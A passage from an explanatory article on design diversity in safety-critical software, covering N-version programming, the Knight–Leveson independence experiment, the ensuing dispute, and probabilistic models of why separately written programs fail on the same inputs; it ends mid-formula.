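# Design Diversity in Safety-Critical Engineering: What It Costs and What It Achieves

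## What design diversity is and why engineers pay for it

Design diversity means performing one function with two or more deliberately different designs, so that a mistake in one does not disable every unit. Nuclear plants, for instance, have shutdown rods, boron-dosed water and a concrete containment, which work by different physical means. Engineers have applied the idea to software since the late 1970s by having separate teams write the same program. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) records the use of this method in railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection systems. Every extra design costs money to write, test and maintain, and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much protection the extra designs provide.

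### Why copies are not enough

The older and cheaper safeguard is redundancy, which means having more than one unit, identical or different, able to do the job. Identical copies protect very well against random breakdown, because parts such as bearings and chips rarely fail in three machines within the same hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, list the usual precautions for redundant computers: separate chassis, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding from the environment. Engineers can then reasonably treat the computers' physical breakdowns as unrelated.

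Design mistakes behave differently. Software does not wear out, so a program's defects are present from its first day. Algirdas Avizienis, the computer scientist who did most to promote diverse software, noted that copying software also copies its dormant faults (Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*). Three identical computers running one flawed program on the same input will produce the same wrong answer, and a voter comparing them will detect no disagreement.

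Suppose a controller must open a relief valve whenever the pressure reaches 100 bar, and three programmers each write a *version* of its software. The first writes "above 100" instead of the specified "100 or above". This mistake in the program is a *fault*, whether or not it has caused harm yet. When a reading of exactly 100 bar arrives, the valve stays shut. This wrong output on a particular input is a *failure*. The second programmer makes the same mistake. The third gets the limit right but mishandles readings that arrive while the sensor is restarting.

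The three versions can be compared on 10,000 recorded readings, of which 100 are at exactly 100 bar and 100 come during a restart, with one reading in both groups. Each version fails on 1 percent of the readings. *Failure independence* means that one version's failure on an input makes another's neither more nor less likely, so an independent version should fail on about one of the 100 readings on which the first version fails. The third version fails on one of them, but the second fails on all 100. A *coincident failure* is any input on which two or more versions fail, whatever the cause. If a voter takes the majority of the three answers, the system fails on 100 of the 10,000 readings, no better than the first version alone.

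Versions can fail together even when their faults are different. If the sensor tended to restart just as the pressure reached 100 bar, the first and third versions would often fail together although their programmers made different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran the best-known test of independence, found that many of the faults behind coincident failures in their programs looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the code (Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). To measure how often versions will fail together, engineers therefore have to run them on the same inputs rather than count matching bugs.

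### The arithmetic of voting

Independence, where it holds, makes voting remarkably powerful. Let each of three versions fail on a given input with probability p, and let the system fail whenever two or more of them do. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third version is right is p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. Adding these gives

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

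With p = 0.001 the system fails with probability 0.000002998, or about three times in a million. Dividing the failure rate of a single version by the failure rate of the diverse system gives the *improvement factor*, here about 334. The factor depends heavily on how good the versions were to begin with:

| Failure probability of one version | Two-out-of-three vote, independent failures | Improvement factor |
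|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 334 |
| 0.000001 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 333,000 |

Voting doesn't help when each version is wrong half the time, and it increases the error rate when versions are wrong more often than that. When a version's probability of error, p, is small, voting reduces the error rate by a factor of about 1/(3p), so a tenfold reduction in p makes that factor about ten times larger.

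A modest amount of shared failure invalidates this calculation. Suppose p is still 0.001, but all three programmers misread the same sentence of the specification, so that all three versions fail on one input in 10,000. The system's failure probability then cannot fall below 0.0001, and the improvement factor cannot exceed 10. A factor of 10 is still a real gain, since voting removes nine failures in ten, but independent failures would have given a factor more than thirty times larger.

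Using several versions can be more reliable than using one and still fall far short of what independence predicts. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single versions failed on average on 0.0007 of inputs and groups of three on 0.00004. That is an improvement factor of about 17, where independence would have given several hundred. The factor of 17 is what matters to an engineer deciding whether to buy a second and third version, but a regulator reviewing a safety calculation that assumed independence has to consider how far the real improvement falls below the assumed one.

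### The 1977 proposal and its economic promise

The idea of checking a calculation by doing it two different ways is older than the computer. Avizienis traces it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate, independent computers (who were then people), preferably using different methods. In 1837, Babbage described arranging a complicated formula in two different ways and punching a set of cards for each.

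Avizienis began work on a software form of this at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, at first calling it "redundant programming". In 1977 he and Liming Chen published it as *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification. The teams were not to communicate about the programming, and were to use different algorithms, languages and tools wherever practical. In operation, all N versions receive the same inputs and a voter selects the majority output. With only two versions, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it by vote, so it must shut down safely or recover some other way.

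Avizienis and Chen based the method on what they called a fundamental conjecture, that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions. Bishop distinguishes the assumption that separate development yields different faults, and so limits coincident failures, from the "much stronger" assumption that the versions fail independently. The conjecture gives no figure for "greatly reduce". Knight and Leveson complained that nobody could test it as it stood, so they tested independence instead, which has an exact meaning and which some practitioners were already assuming.

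The economic case depended on something close to the strong assumption. Under the formula, three versions that each fail on one input in a thousand can be voted together to match a single program that fails on three in a million. The single program would run through some 333,000 test inputs on average before showing a failure, while each of the three versions would need only 1,000, so a developer could replace a very long test campaign with three short ones. In a 1984 paper that Knight and Leveson quote, Avizienis concluded that combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation, the systematic checking of a program against its requirements, might lower cost while raising reliability. In 1990 he still expected developers to recover the higher initial cost of several versions through faster release, less spending on verification, and competition among small suppliers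 who could each bid to write one.

A second saving was in checking test results, since working out the correct answers to thousands of test cases by hand is slow and expensive. With two versions, a developer can run both on the same inputs before release and investigate only the disagreements, which is called *back-to-back testing*. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), collected these arguments, along with a suggestion that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and that buyers could get versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. They observed that all these arguments depended on the assumption that separately written programs very rarely give the same wrong answer to the same input. When two versions do, back-to-back testing does not detect the error.

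The method Avizienis described in 1990 was also much stricter than the promise of cheap versions suggests. It required a coordinating team, mandatory isolation rules, written records of every exchange with the programmers, and an unusually good specification. These precautions should reduce shared faults, but they add to the cost of the extra programs.

### One failure in a billion hours

Few people would have relied so heavily on an assumption about programmers' mistakes if they could have reached the reliability they needed another way. The best-known reliability target comes from civil aviation. According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in August 2024, a catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane) should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight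 hour.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from accident statistics and a round guess. The European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and attributes about 10 percent of the total to aircraft systems. That leaves 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness divides this among an assumed 100 or so failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, which allows 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

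Besides the number, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. It counts any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent as a single failure. For complex systems, the FAA and manufacturers also use development assurance, planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. This work is the main alternative to spending the same money on design diversity.

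Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a slightly stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail for the first time. Even with ten thousand units, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure would be weak evidence of the rate. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the trend does not help either. When Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment, they estimated that it would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program, just to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target.

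Ordinary testing can show a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per execution, since a program that runs once a second completes a million executions in under twelve days. If three such versions failed independently, a system that voted on their outputs would fail on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions, or with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli also calculated that without the independence assumption, the probability of system failure in an hour could be anywhere between 0 and about 10⁻².

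Nobody can check the independence assumption at this level of reliability either. In another of their examples, each version fails about once in 10⁵ hours, and if the versions fail independently, the system's failure rate is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If coincident failures actually occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 300 times as often, testers could run the system for a century and most likely never see one, so they might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can refute independence in programs that fail often enough for the failures to be counted, but they cannot confirm it in programs as reliable as an airliner needs.

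This argument is very hard to refute, and it rules out certifying a system simply by multiplying the failure rates of its versions. Diversity can still be useful, because many systems have reliability targets that testing can reach, and there an engineer can measure an improvement factor of 10 or 20 and put a price on it. Bishop asks "does software diversity buy you more reliability?" and adds that if it is ineffective or too costly, engineers may find better value elsewhere in the system. Each case should be judged by how far the extra designs reduced joint failure, what they cost, and what the same money would have done for one well-checked design.

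Buyers of AI models now face the same choice. An *AI lineage* is a line of models developed from its own base training, separately from other lines. An organisation that wants one model to check another can pay for a model from a second lineage or run another copy of the first. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) report an early measurement in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 48 programs that AI agents had written to Knight and Leveson's specification. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in threes still cut the mean number of failures by a factor of about 3, from 387 to 131, but full independence would have cut it to less than one. Whether a second lineage is worth its price depends on how much less often separately trained models fail on the same inputs than copies of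 a single model do.

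## The Knight–Leveson experiment: 27 programs from one specification

Researchers had written programs in several versions before 1984, but none had tested whether the versions failed independently. Two teams had assumed independence and counted their programs as correct whenever the outputs agreed. Other teams had found shared mistakes, but their studies did not allow a statistical conclusion. Knight and Leveson designed their experiment specifically to test independence. They needed far more versions than anybody would put on an aircraft, and had to run them until the failures were numerous enough to count.

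### The task and the tests

Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. They set the same programming task to graduate students and final-year undergraduates, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company and involved a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results, using rules supplied with the input, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces a 15-by-15 table of yes-or-no values, a list of 15 more, and the launch decision, for a total of 241 values.

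The Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a three-version study and found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it with those in mind. They told the students the purpose of the experiment and instructed them not to discuss the work with each other, though anyone could consult textbooks or a mathematician. Students sent questions by e-mail, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, every programmer got the answer. They all wrote in Pascal and could organise the work however they liked. According to their own logs, they spent an average of about 48 hours each on reading, design and debugging.

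Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed between programs because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. This was a coarse screen, since a program that fails on 0.07 percent of inputs passes 200 such tests about 87 percent of the time. Even the worst program in the experiment, which failed on nearly 1 percent of inputs, had roughly a one-in-seven chance of passing.

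Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the outputs with those of a 28th "gold" program, which the Research Triangle Institute had already run on several million cases. They recorded a failure if any of the 241 values differed or the program crashed. To keep harmless rounding differences from counting as failures, they had told every student to make all numerical comparisons with a supplied function that used six significant digits. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so at one event every ten minutes, a million inputs would cover about twenty years.

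### A hundred standard deviations

Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed 9,656 times, slightly more than half of the 18,962 failures across all the programs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

If the programs had failed independently, about 127 joint failures would be expected, compared with the 1,255 observed. For example, version 3 failed on 2,297 of the million inputs and version 22 on 9,656. If their failures were independent, both should have failed on about 1,000,000 × 0.002297 × 0.009656, or 22, inputs, but both failed on 52. Adding the expected counts for all 351 pairs of programs gives 127.7. This sum counts an input three times if three programs fail on it, and correcting for that leaves 126.8.

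Knight and Leveson reached the expected number by a more direct route. If pᵢ is the failure rate of version i, then under independence the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

Whatever remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail. With the published failure counts, P is 0.0001268. Over n = 1,000,000 inputs the expected number is nP = 126.8, with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)), or about 11.3. The test statistic z is the gap between the observed and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations:

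z = (1,255 − 126.8) / 11.3 ≈ 100.

The paper reports a test statistic of 100.51, while the published counts give 100.2, but any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gets 127 expected against 1,255 observed. It notes that the statistical approximation is unreliable for failure probabilities close to zero, though the gap here is far too wide for this to matter.

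The programs were further from independence than the total of 1,255 suggests. The table breaks the total down by how many programs failed on the same input. The expected numbers follow from the individual failure rates. The last column gives the number of possible groups of three programs in which a majority is wrong on such an input.

| Programs failing together | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence | Groups of three with a wrong majority, per input |
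|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126.3 | 25 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 | 73 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 | 142 |
| 5 | 73 | below 0.001 | 230 |
| 6 | 32 | below 0.001 | 335 |
| 7 | 12 | below 0.001 | 455 |
| 8 | 2 | below 0.001 | 588 |

Independent programs should have produced less than one input on which three or more failed, and there were 704.

Some pairs of versions failed on almost the same inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed, whereas only 0.3 shared failures would be expected by chance. Versions 12 and 14, from Irvine, both failed on all 71 inputs on which version 7, from Virginia, failed, so a voter that combined these three would have done no better than version 7 alone. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, which is evidence against the explanation that classmates had learned the same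 bad habits from the same lecturers.

### What voting in threes bought

The 27 programs form 2,925 possible voting triples. If exactly two programs fail on an input, the vote goes wrong in the 25 triples that contain both. If three fail, it goes wrong in 73, namely the triple of all three and the 72 that combine two of them with a program that answered correctly. Multiplying the table's last column by the number of inputs observed and adding up the rows gives 107,324 failures, an average of 36.7 per triple in a million inputs.

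The average single program failed 702 times, so voting cut failures by a factor of 19. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports average failure probabilities of 0.00069833 for single programs and 0.00003667 for triples, which give the same ratio. Knight and Leveson later rounded the second number to 0.00004, which gives the factor of about 17.

If the programs had failed independently, the 351 pairs would be expected to fail together on the same input 127.7 times in total, or 0.364 times per pair. A triple contains three pairs, so the average triple would have failed about 1.09 times in a million inputs, a rate of 0.0000011. The real triples failed about 34 times as often (37 times if calculated from their rounded failure rate of 0.00004). Nearly two-thirds of their failures came from the 361 inputs on which four or more programs failed.

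The factor of 19 also depends heavily on one bad program. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst version, the average failure rate of single programs fell by half, but that of triples fell only from 0.0000367 to 0.0000317, so the ratio dropped to 11. The worst program usually failed alone, and the other two programs in a triple could then outvote it. As they removed more of the poor versions, the ratio fell to 7 after four removals, but had risen to 47 after nine. An engineer therefore can't apply 19, or any other single figure from this experiment, to a different project.

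Eight of the 27 programs, each running alone, failed less often than the average triple. But no buyer could have picked them out beforehand, because all 27 had passed their acceptance tests.

### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. The unshared faults they describe are ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's return value on one path, so it returned whatever was in memory, and the program failed 607 times. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j] in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures.

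The shared faults were subtler. Several of the launch conditions require the program to compare angles, but four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function used only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine barely changes as the angle does. For example, 3.14159 and 3.14109 radians (180 degrees and slightly less) differ at six digits, but both cosines round to −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats the two angles as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it contributed little to coincident failure, making more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

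Another shared mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle. If the three points are on a line, the angle is zero when the corner point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is between the others. More than one programmer checked for zero and forgot 180. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because their algorithms used the test differently. Whenever the more reliable program failed, the other failed too.

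In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the failures of each version. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases apparently different errors produced correlated failures, because certain inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. These findings fit the theory that inputs vary in difficulty.

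Knight and Leveson concluded that the specification was not to blame. It had already been used in the earlier study, and they thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity, inconsistency or omission. The cosine mistake came from ignorance of numerical analysis, and the missing 180 degrees from an incomplete grasp of the geometry. A clearer specification would not obviously have prevented either. However, Knight and Leveson were judging a document they had written themselves. When Ron and colleagues gave the same text to AI coding agents in 2026, they traced many shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages.

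They also suggested that compilers and testing might remove one-off slips more easily than misconceptions that programmers share. If so, the faults that survive testing will be disproportionately shared, and testing each version harder will improve the programs without making their remaining failures any more independent.

### The quarrel with UCLA

The criticism came almost entirely from Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In 1990 Knight and Leveson published a reply that quotes the critics and answers them one at a time.

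The main criticism of Knight and Leveson was that they had not tested N-version programming. Avizienis wrote that their numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers", and he noted that they had no documented isolation rules or strict communication protocol. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as UCLA had published it. They said that they had handled questions the same way UCLA did, and that some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart without knowing of each other.

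Avizienis and his colleagues conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. That might be true, but nobody had compared such a process with the experiment's in a controlled study. The analysis by Brilliant and colleagues suggests otherwise. They judged that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures, though two of the three had run the original experiment. Their judgment covered only minor differences, so whether large, deliberate differences in method would help remained an open question.

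The critics also said that UCLA had got different results. Six teams there had written an automatic landing program in six languages, and the researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and one more pair among the five found in later testing. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and had not published failure rates for the six programs. The cosine mistake supports this distinction, because four programs shared it but it caused hardly any joint failures. Knight and Leveson added that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, had since measured failures in another set of programs and had also rejected independence.

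The launch problem had a six-page specification, and its shortest program had 327 lines, while the landing problem had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson considered both tiny by industrial standards. They argued that the longer specification was a weakness because it laid down algorithms and intermediate results, which made the six programs nearly identical in design. This criticism is hard to answer because Avizienis's own rules required specification writers to leave out instructions on how to solve the problem.

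Joseph objected to the small acceptance test and to the quality of the programs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had done their own testing beforehand, and that the 200 cases served only to confirm that the programs were fit for the experiment. Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. More testing might not have changed the outcome. A 1988 study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, using eight versions of another program, found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

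Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever a majority of its versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Joseph maintained that a voter gives a wrong answer only when the errors are similar, since otherwise it detects a disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces nothing when it should produce something has also failed, and that by Joseph's standard one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. This is a good answer for flight controls, which have to keep working, but it is less convincing for a railway signal, which can fail safely by turning red. A better answer for this experiment is that the results were identical when Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 values, as critics had suggested. Each value is a yes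 or a no, so two programs that are both wrong about it must agree, and the voter accepts their answer.

The remaining objection is that the programmers were students, all but a few with less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. UCLA's programmers had worked in pairs for twelve weeks of the summer on full-time pay. Knight and Leveson replied that all of these experiments had used students, and that professionals might well make less varied mistakes than beginners. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience made faults whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student with no such experience, though a single case proves little. Shape of Code attributes the experiment's error rate to the use of students, citing the much lower rates in later studies with human programmers. But lower error rates would not make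 the remaining failures independent, and Knight and Leveson had set out to test independence.

### What they claimed and what they left open

Knight and Leveson formally concluded only that the versions did not fail independently on this problem. A calculation that assumes independence may therefore overestimate the system's reliability. They wrote that they did not know whether the result extended to other programs. They also accepted that an experiment with small programs leaves out the connections between components, where many of the faults in large systems arise. But they thought few projects could afford to duplicate an entire large system, and that developers would more likely duplicate a few small critical functions much like the one in the experiment.

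Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming does not work or that nobody should use it. They thought a developer might still reach a reliability target by adding versions and predicting the result with a model that allows for coincident errors. In a manuscript of the 1986 paper, they suggested deferring use of the method in life-critical systems "until further evidence is available". The version of this advice they quoted in 1990 is much milder and applies only where the reliability analysis assumed independence.

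In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson added that the method would not be their first choice for improving safety, and that they knew of only one university experiment, Shimeall and Leveson's, that had compared it with other uses of the same money. They had already proposed a different line of research in their 1986 paper. They noted that hardware engineers work out how several units could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. Knight and Leveson thought software might need an equivalent.

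## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Programs written by two teams that never communicate may still tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why with a short probability argument in the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and this alone is enough to make failures coincide.

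### Inputs that many programmers get wrong

The Eckhardt–Lee model treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs a development process might produce. A manager can fix the specification, the methods and the team, but can't know which faults the finished program will contain. For each input x, the *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with a process that can produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three fail on a certain input and the fourth does not, so the difficulty of that input is 0.7.

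In the model, an input can be difficult for any reason. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that blind spots programmers share from their schooling or reference books appear as high difficulty. These blind spots do not contradict the assumption that the teams work in isolation.

Suppose two isolated teams each write a version of a program using the same process, and the system fails only if both versions fail, as when either of two computers can shut down a reactor. Each version fails on a given input x with probability θ(x). Because the teams worked separately, their versions' failures on x are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

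In service, however, the input varies. Let E stand for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A single version then fails with probability E[θ] and both versions fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate at which the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in service is equally difficult. If difficulty varies at all, the versions will on average fail together more often than they would if they failed independently, however strictly the manager separates the teams.

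Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 expected under independence. If the first version has failed, the input must be hard, so the second version fails with probability 0.1 rather than 0.001. The table compares this with a process that has the same average reliability but for which every input is equally hard.

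| | Every input has θ = 0.001 | 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Both of two versions fail | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 0.000003 | 0.00028 |
| Improvement factor of a two-out-of-three vote | 334 | 3.6 |

Versions can fail less often without coming closer to independence. If only one input in 10,000 were hard, and θ were still 0.1 on those inputs, each version would fail with probability 0.00001 and both would fail together with probability 0.000001. Adding the second version would still reduce failures tenfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would now be 100,000-fold.

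Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate θ, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one, about 99 percent of inputs never caused a failure, and the difficulty of the others ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. A single version failed with probability 0.0002. A majority vote among five versions lowered this by a factor of about 100, but would have lowered it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting the probability below one in a billion would have taken 17 versions, rather than the five needed if failures were independent.

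Adding versions can make failure more likely. On an input of difficulty θ = 0.6, a single program fails with probability 0.6, a vote among three with probability 0.648, and a vote among five with probability 0.683. If enough such inputs occur in service, voting is worse than using one program, even though a single program may be right on nearly all inputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed that voting is better on average whenever no input has a difficulty above one half.

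### Teams with different weak points

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both teams work in the same way. Process A and process B might use different programming languages or testing methods, for instance, and so have different difficulty functions, θA and θB. The probability of joint failure is then

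P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the two processes are identical, the covariance equals the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula.

Suppose that each process finds 1 percent of inputs hard, with θ = 0.1, and never fails on the rest. Each version still fails with probability 0.001, but the joint failure rate depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

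| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.00005 |
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.000001 |
| 0% | 0 |

If the two versions' hard inputs do not overlap, the versions never fail together, although both may be faulty. The covariance is then −0.000001, which exactly cancels the product of the two failure rates. If B's hard inputs were scattered at random, the overlap would be 1 percent and the joint failure rate would equal the one that independence predicts. Halving the overlap halves the joint failure rate, so two processes can be far from independent and still be worth combining.

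This is the theoretical case for *forced diversity*, in which a manager requires the teams to work differently instead of relying on chance. A short proof supports it. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, and averaging it over inputs gives

E[θA θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

A pair of versions, one from development process A and one from process B, fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. A manager with no reason to expect an all-A pair to be better or worse than an all-B pair should therefore commission one of each. Salako and Strigini proved that this still holds when the same outside events affect both teams. Littlewood and Miller reached a similar result for larger systems that work as long as one version does. If five versions are to come from three equally good processes, two from A, two from B and one from C is better than three from A and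 one each from B and C.

The advice can fail when one process is much worse than the other. Suppose B's programs fail with probability 0.2 on A's hard inputs and with probability 0.5 on another 1 percent of inputs that A handles perfectly. B's main weakness is on different inputs from A's, but an AB pair still fails together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, twice the rate of an AA pair. Majority voting can also fail more often than a single version. Suppose the hard inputs fall into three equal groups, and version A fails on groups 1 and 2, B on groups 2 and 3, and C on groups 3 and 1. On every hard input, two of the three versions are wrong and the vote fails, whereas A alone would fail on only two-thirds of them. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for allocating processes in two-out-of-three systems.

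Negative covariance is possible, but the known cases are rather special. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in an experiment where Knight and Paul Ammann had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues regard the negative case as contrived. Bishop describes another negative case in a set of reactor protection programs. A fault in one program could only produce a wrong "1", while a fault in the corresponding part of another could only produce a wrong "0". Since the correct answer is either 0 or 1, the two could never be wrong at once.

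Deciding which differences a manager should impose is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, write that the two processes should ideally be complementary, each weakest where the other is strongest. But engineers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods in such detail, and most of what they know concerns mistakes rather than failures in service. A rule that prevents a common mistake does little to prevent joint failures if the mistake hardly ever causes them, as with the cosine mistake in the Knight–Leveson programs. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that simply separating the teams may be the most important measure. They would add any cheap measure that might help and has no obvious drawback. They expect differences in the overall design to do more than differences in coding, because a different design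 also changes the coding problems each team has to solve.

A more ambitious kind of forced diversity gives the two versions different physical measurements. One version might detect a reactor fault from temperature and the other from pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider this an effective way to pursue reliability, but conclude that some covariance probably remains, since a plant condition that is hard to recognise from temperature may also be hard to recognise from pressure.

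### Errors that shared logic hides and then exposes

Inputs can be hard for reasons that have little to do with programmers. Bishop and Pullen discovered one such reason, *error masking*, in a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had written reactor protection programs for that project. Bishop and Pullen could switch on individual faults and measure how often each pair caused failures on the same input. They divided this rate by the rate expected if the faults caused failures independently, and called the ratio the dependency factor, D. Several groups of fault pairs had nearly the same high value of D, although the faults, the data they used and their failure rates had little or nothing in common.

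Bishop and Pullen eventually traced the pattern to the logic that produced the output. The program had to output "true" if any one of several conditions was true, an operation called OR. Suppose a fault sometimes makes one condition true when it should be false. If another condition is true, the output is still correct, so the fault affects the output only when all the conditions should be false. Bishop compares the OR to a shutter that opens at the same moment in both versions, because the same inputs control it.

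Let P₀ be the probability that a fault-free program would output "false", and let the two versions make internal errors independently, with probabilities a and b. The first version then visibly fails with probability of about aP₀ and the second with about bP₀. Both errors are visible together with probability of about abP₀, so

D ≈ abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀.

The error rates a and b cancel, which explains why such different faults had the same dependency factor. With P₀ = 0.01 and a = b = 0.1, each version fails with probability 0.001 and both fail together with probability 0.0001, as in the first example of hard inputs. Here the hard inputs are those on which the shutter is open.

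Like an OR, selecting a maximum or minimum or choosing between branches of a program can hide errors, as can any calculation that reduces many values to fewer. Keeping the teams apart or using different programming languages does not remove the effect, because the OR is part of what the program is supposed to do.

Knight and Leveson's launch problem contains many logical ORs. Bishop reports that masking in this problem could produce dependency factors of 10 to 100 and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case, which is another reason not to apply Knight and Leveson's figures to other software. But masking cannot be the only cause of joint failures. Bishop notes that they also limited the gain from voting in later experiments whose programs had little scope for masking.

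### What testing does to dependence

Both models describe finished programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) adds a stage in which testers run each version on a set of inputs and correct every fault that causes a failure. This makes each version more reliable, but testing both on the same inputs also makes them more alike.

For a given input x, let ξ(x,t) be the probability that a version still fails on x after passing through test set t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the test sets that the testers might have drawn up. If each version gets its own independently chosen test set, both still fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one, the probability is

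ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x,T)),

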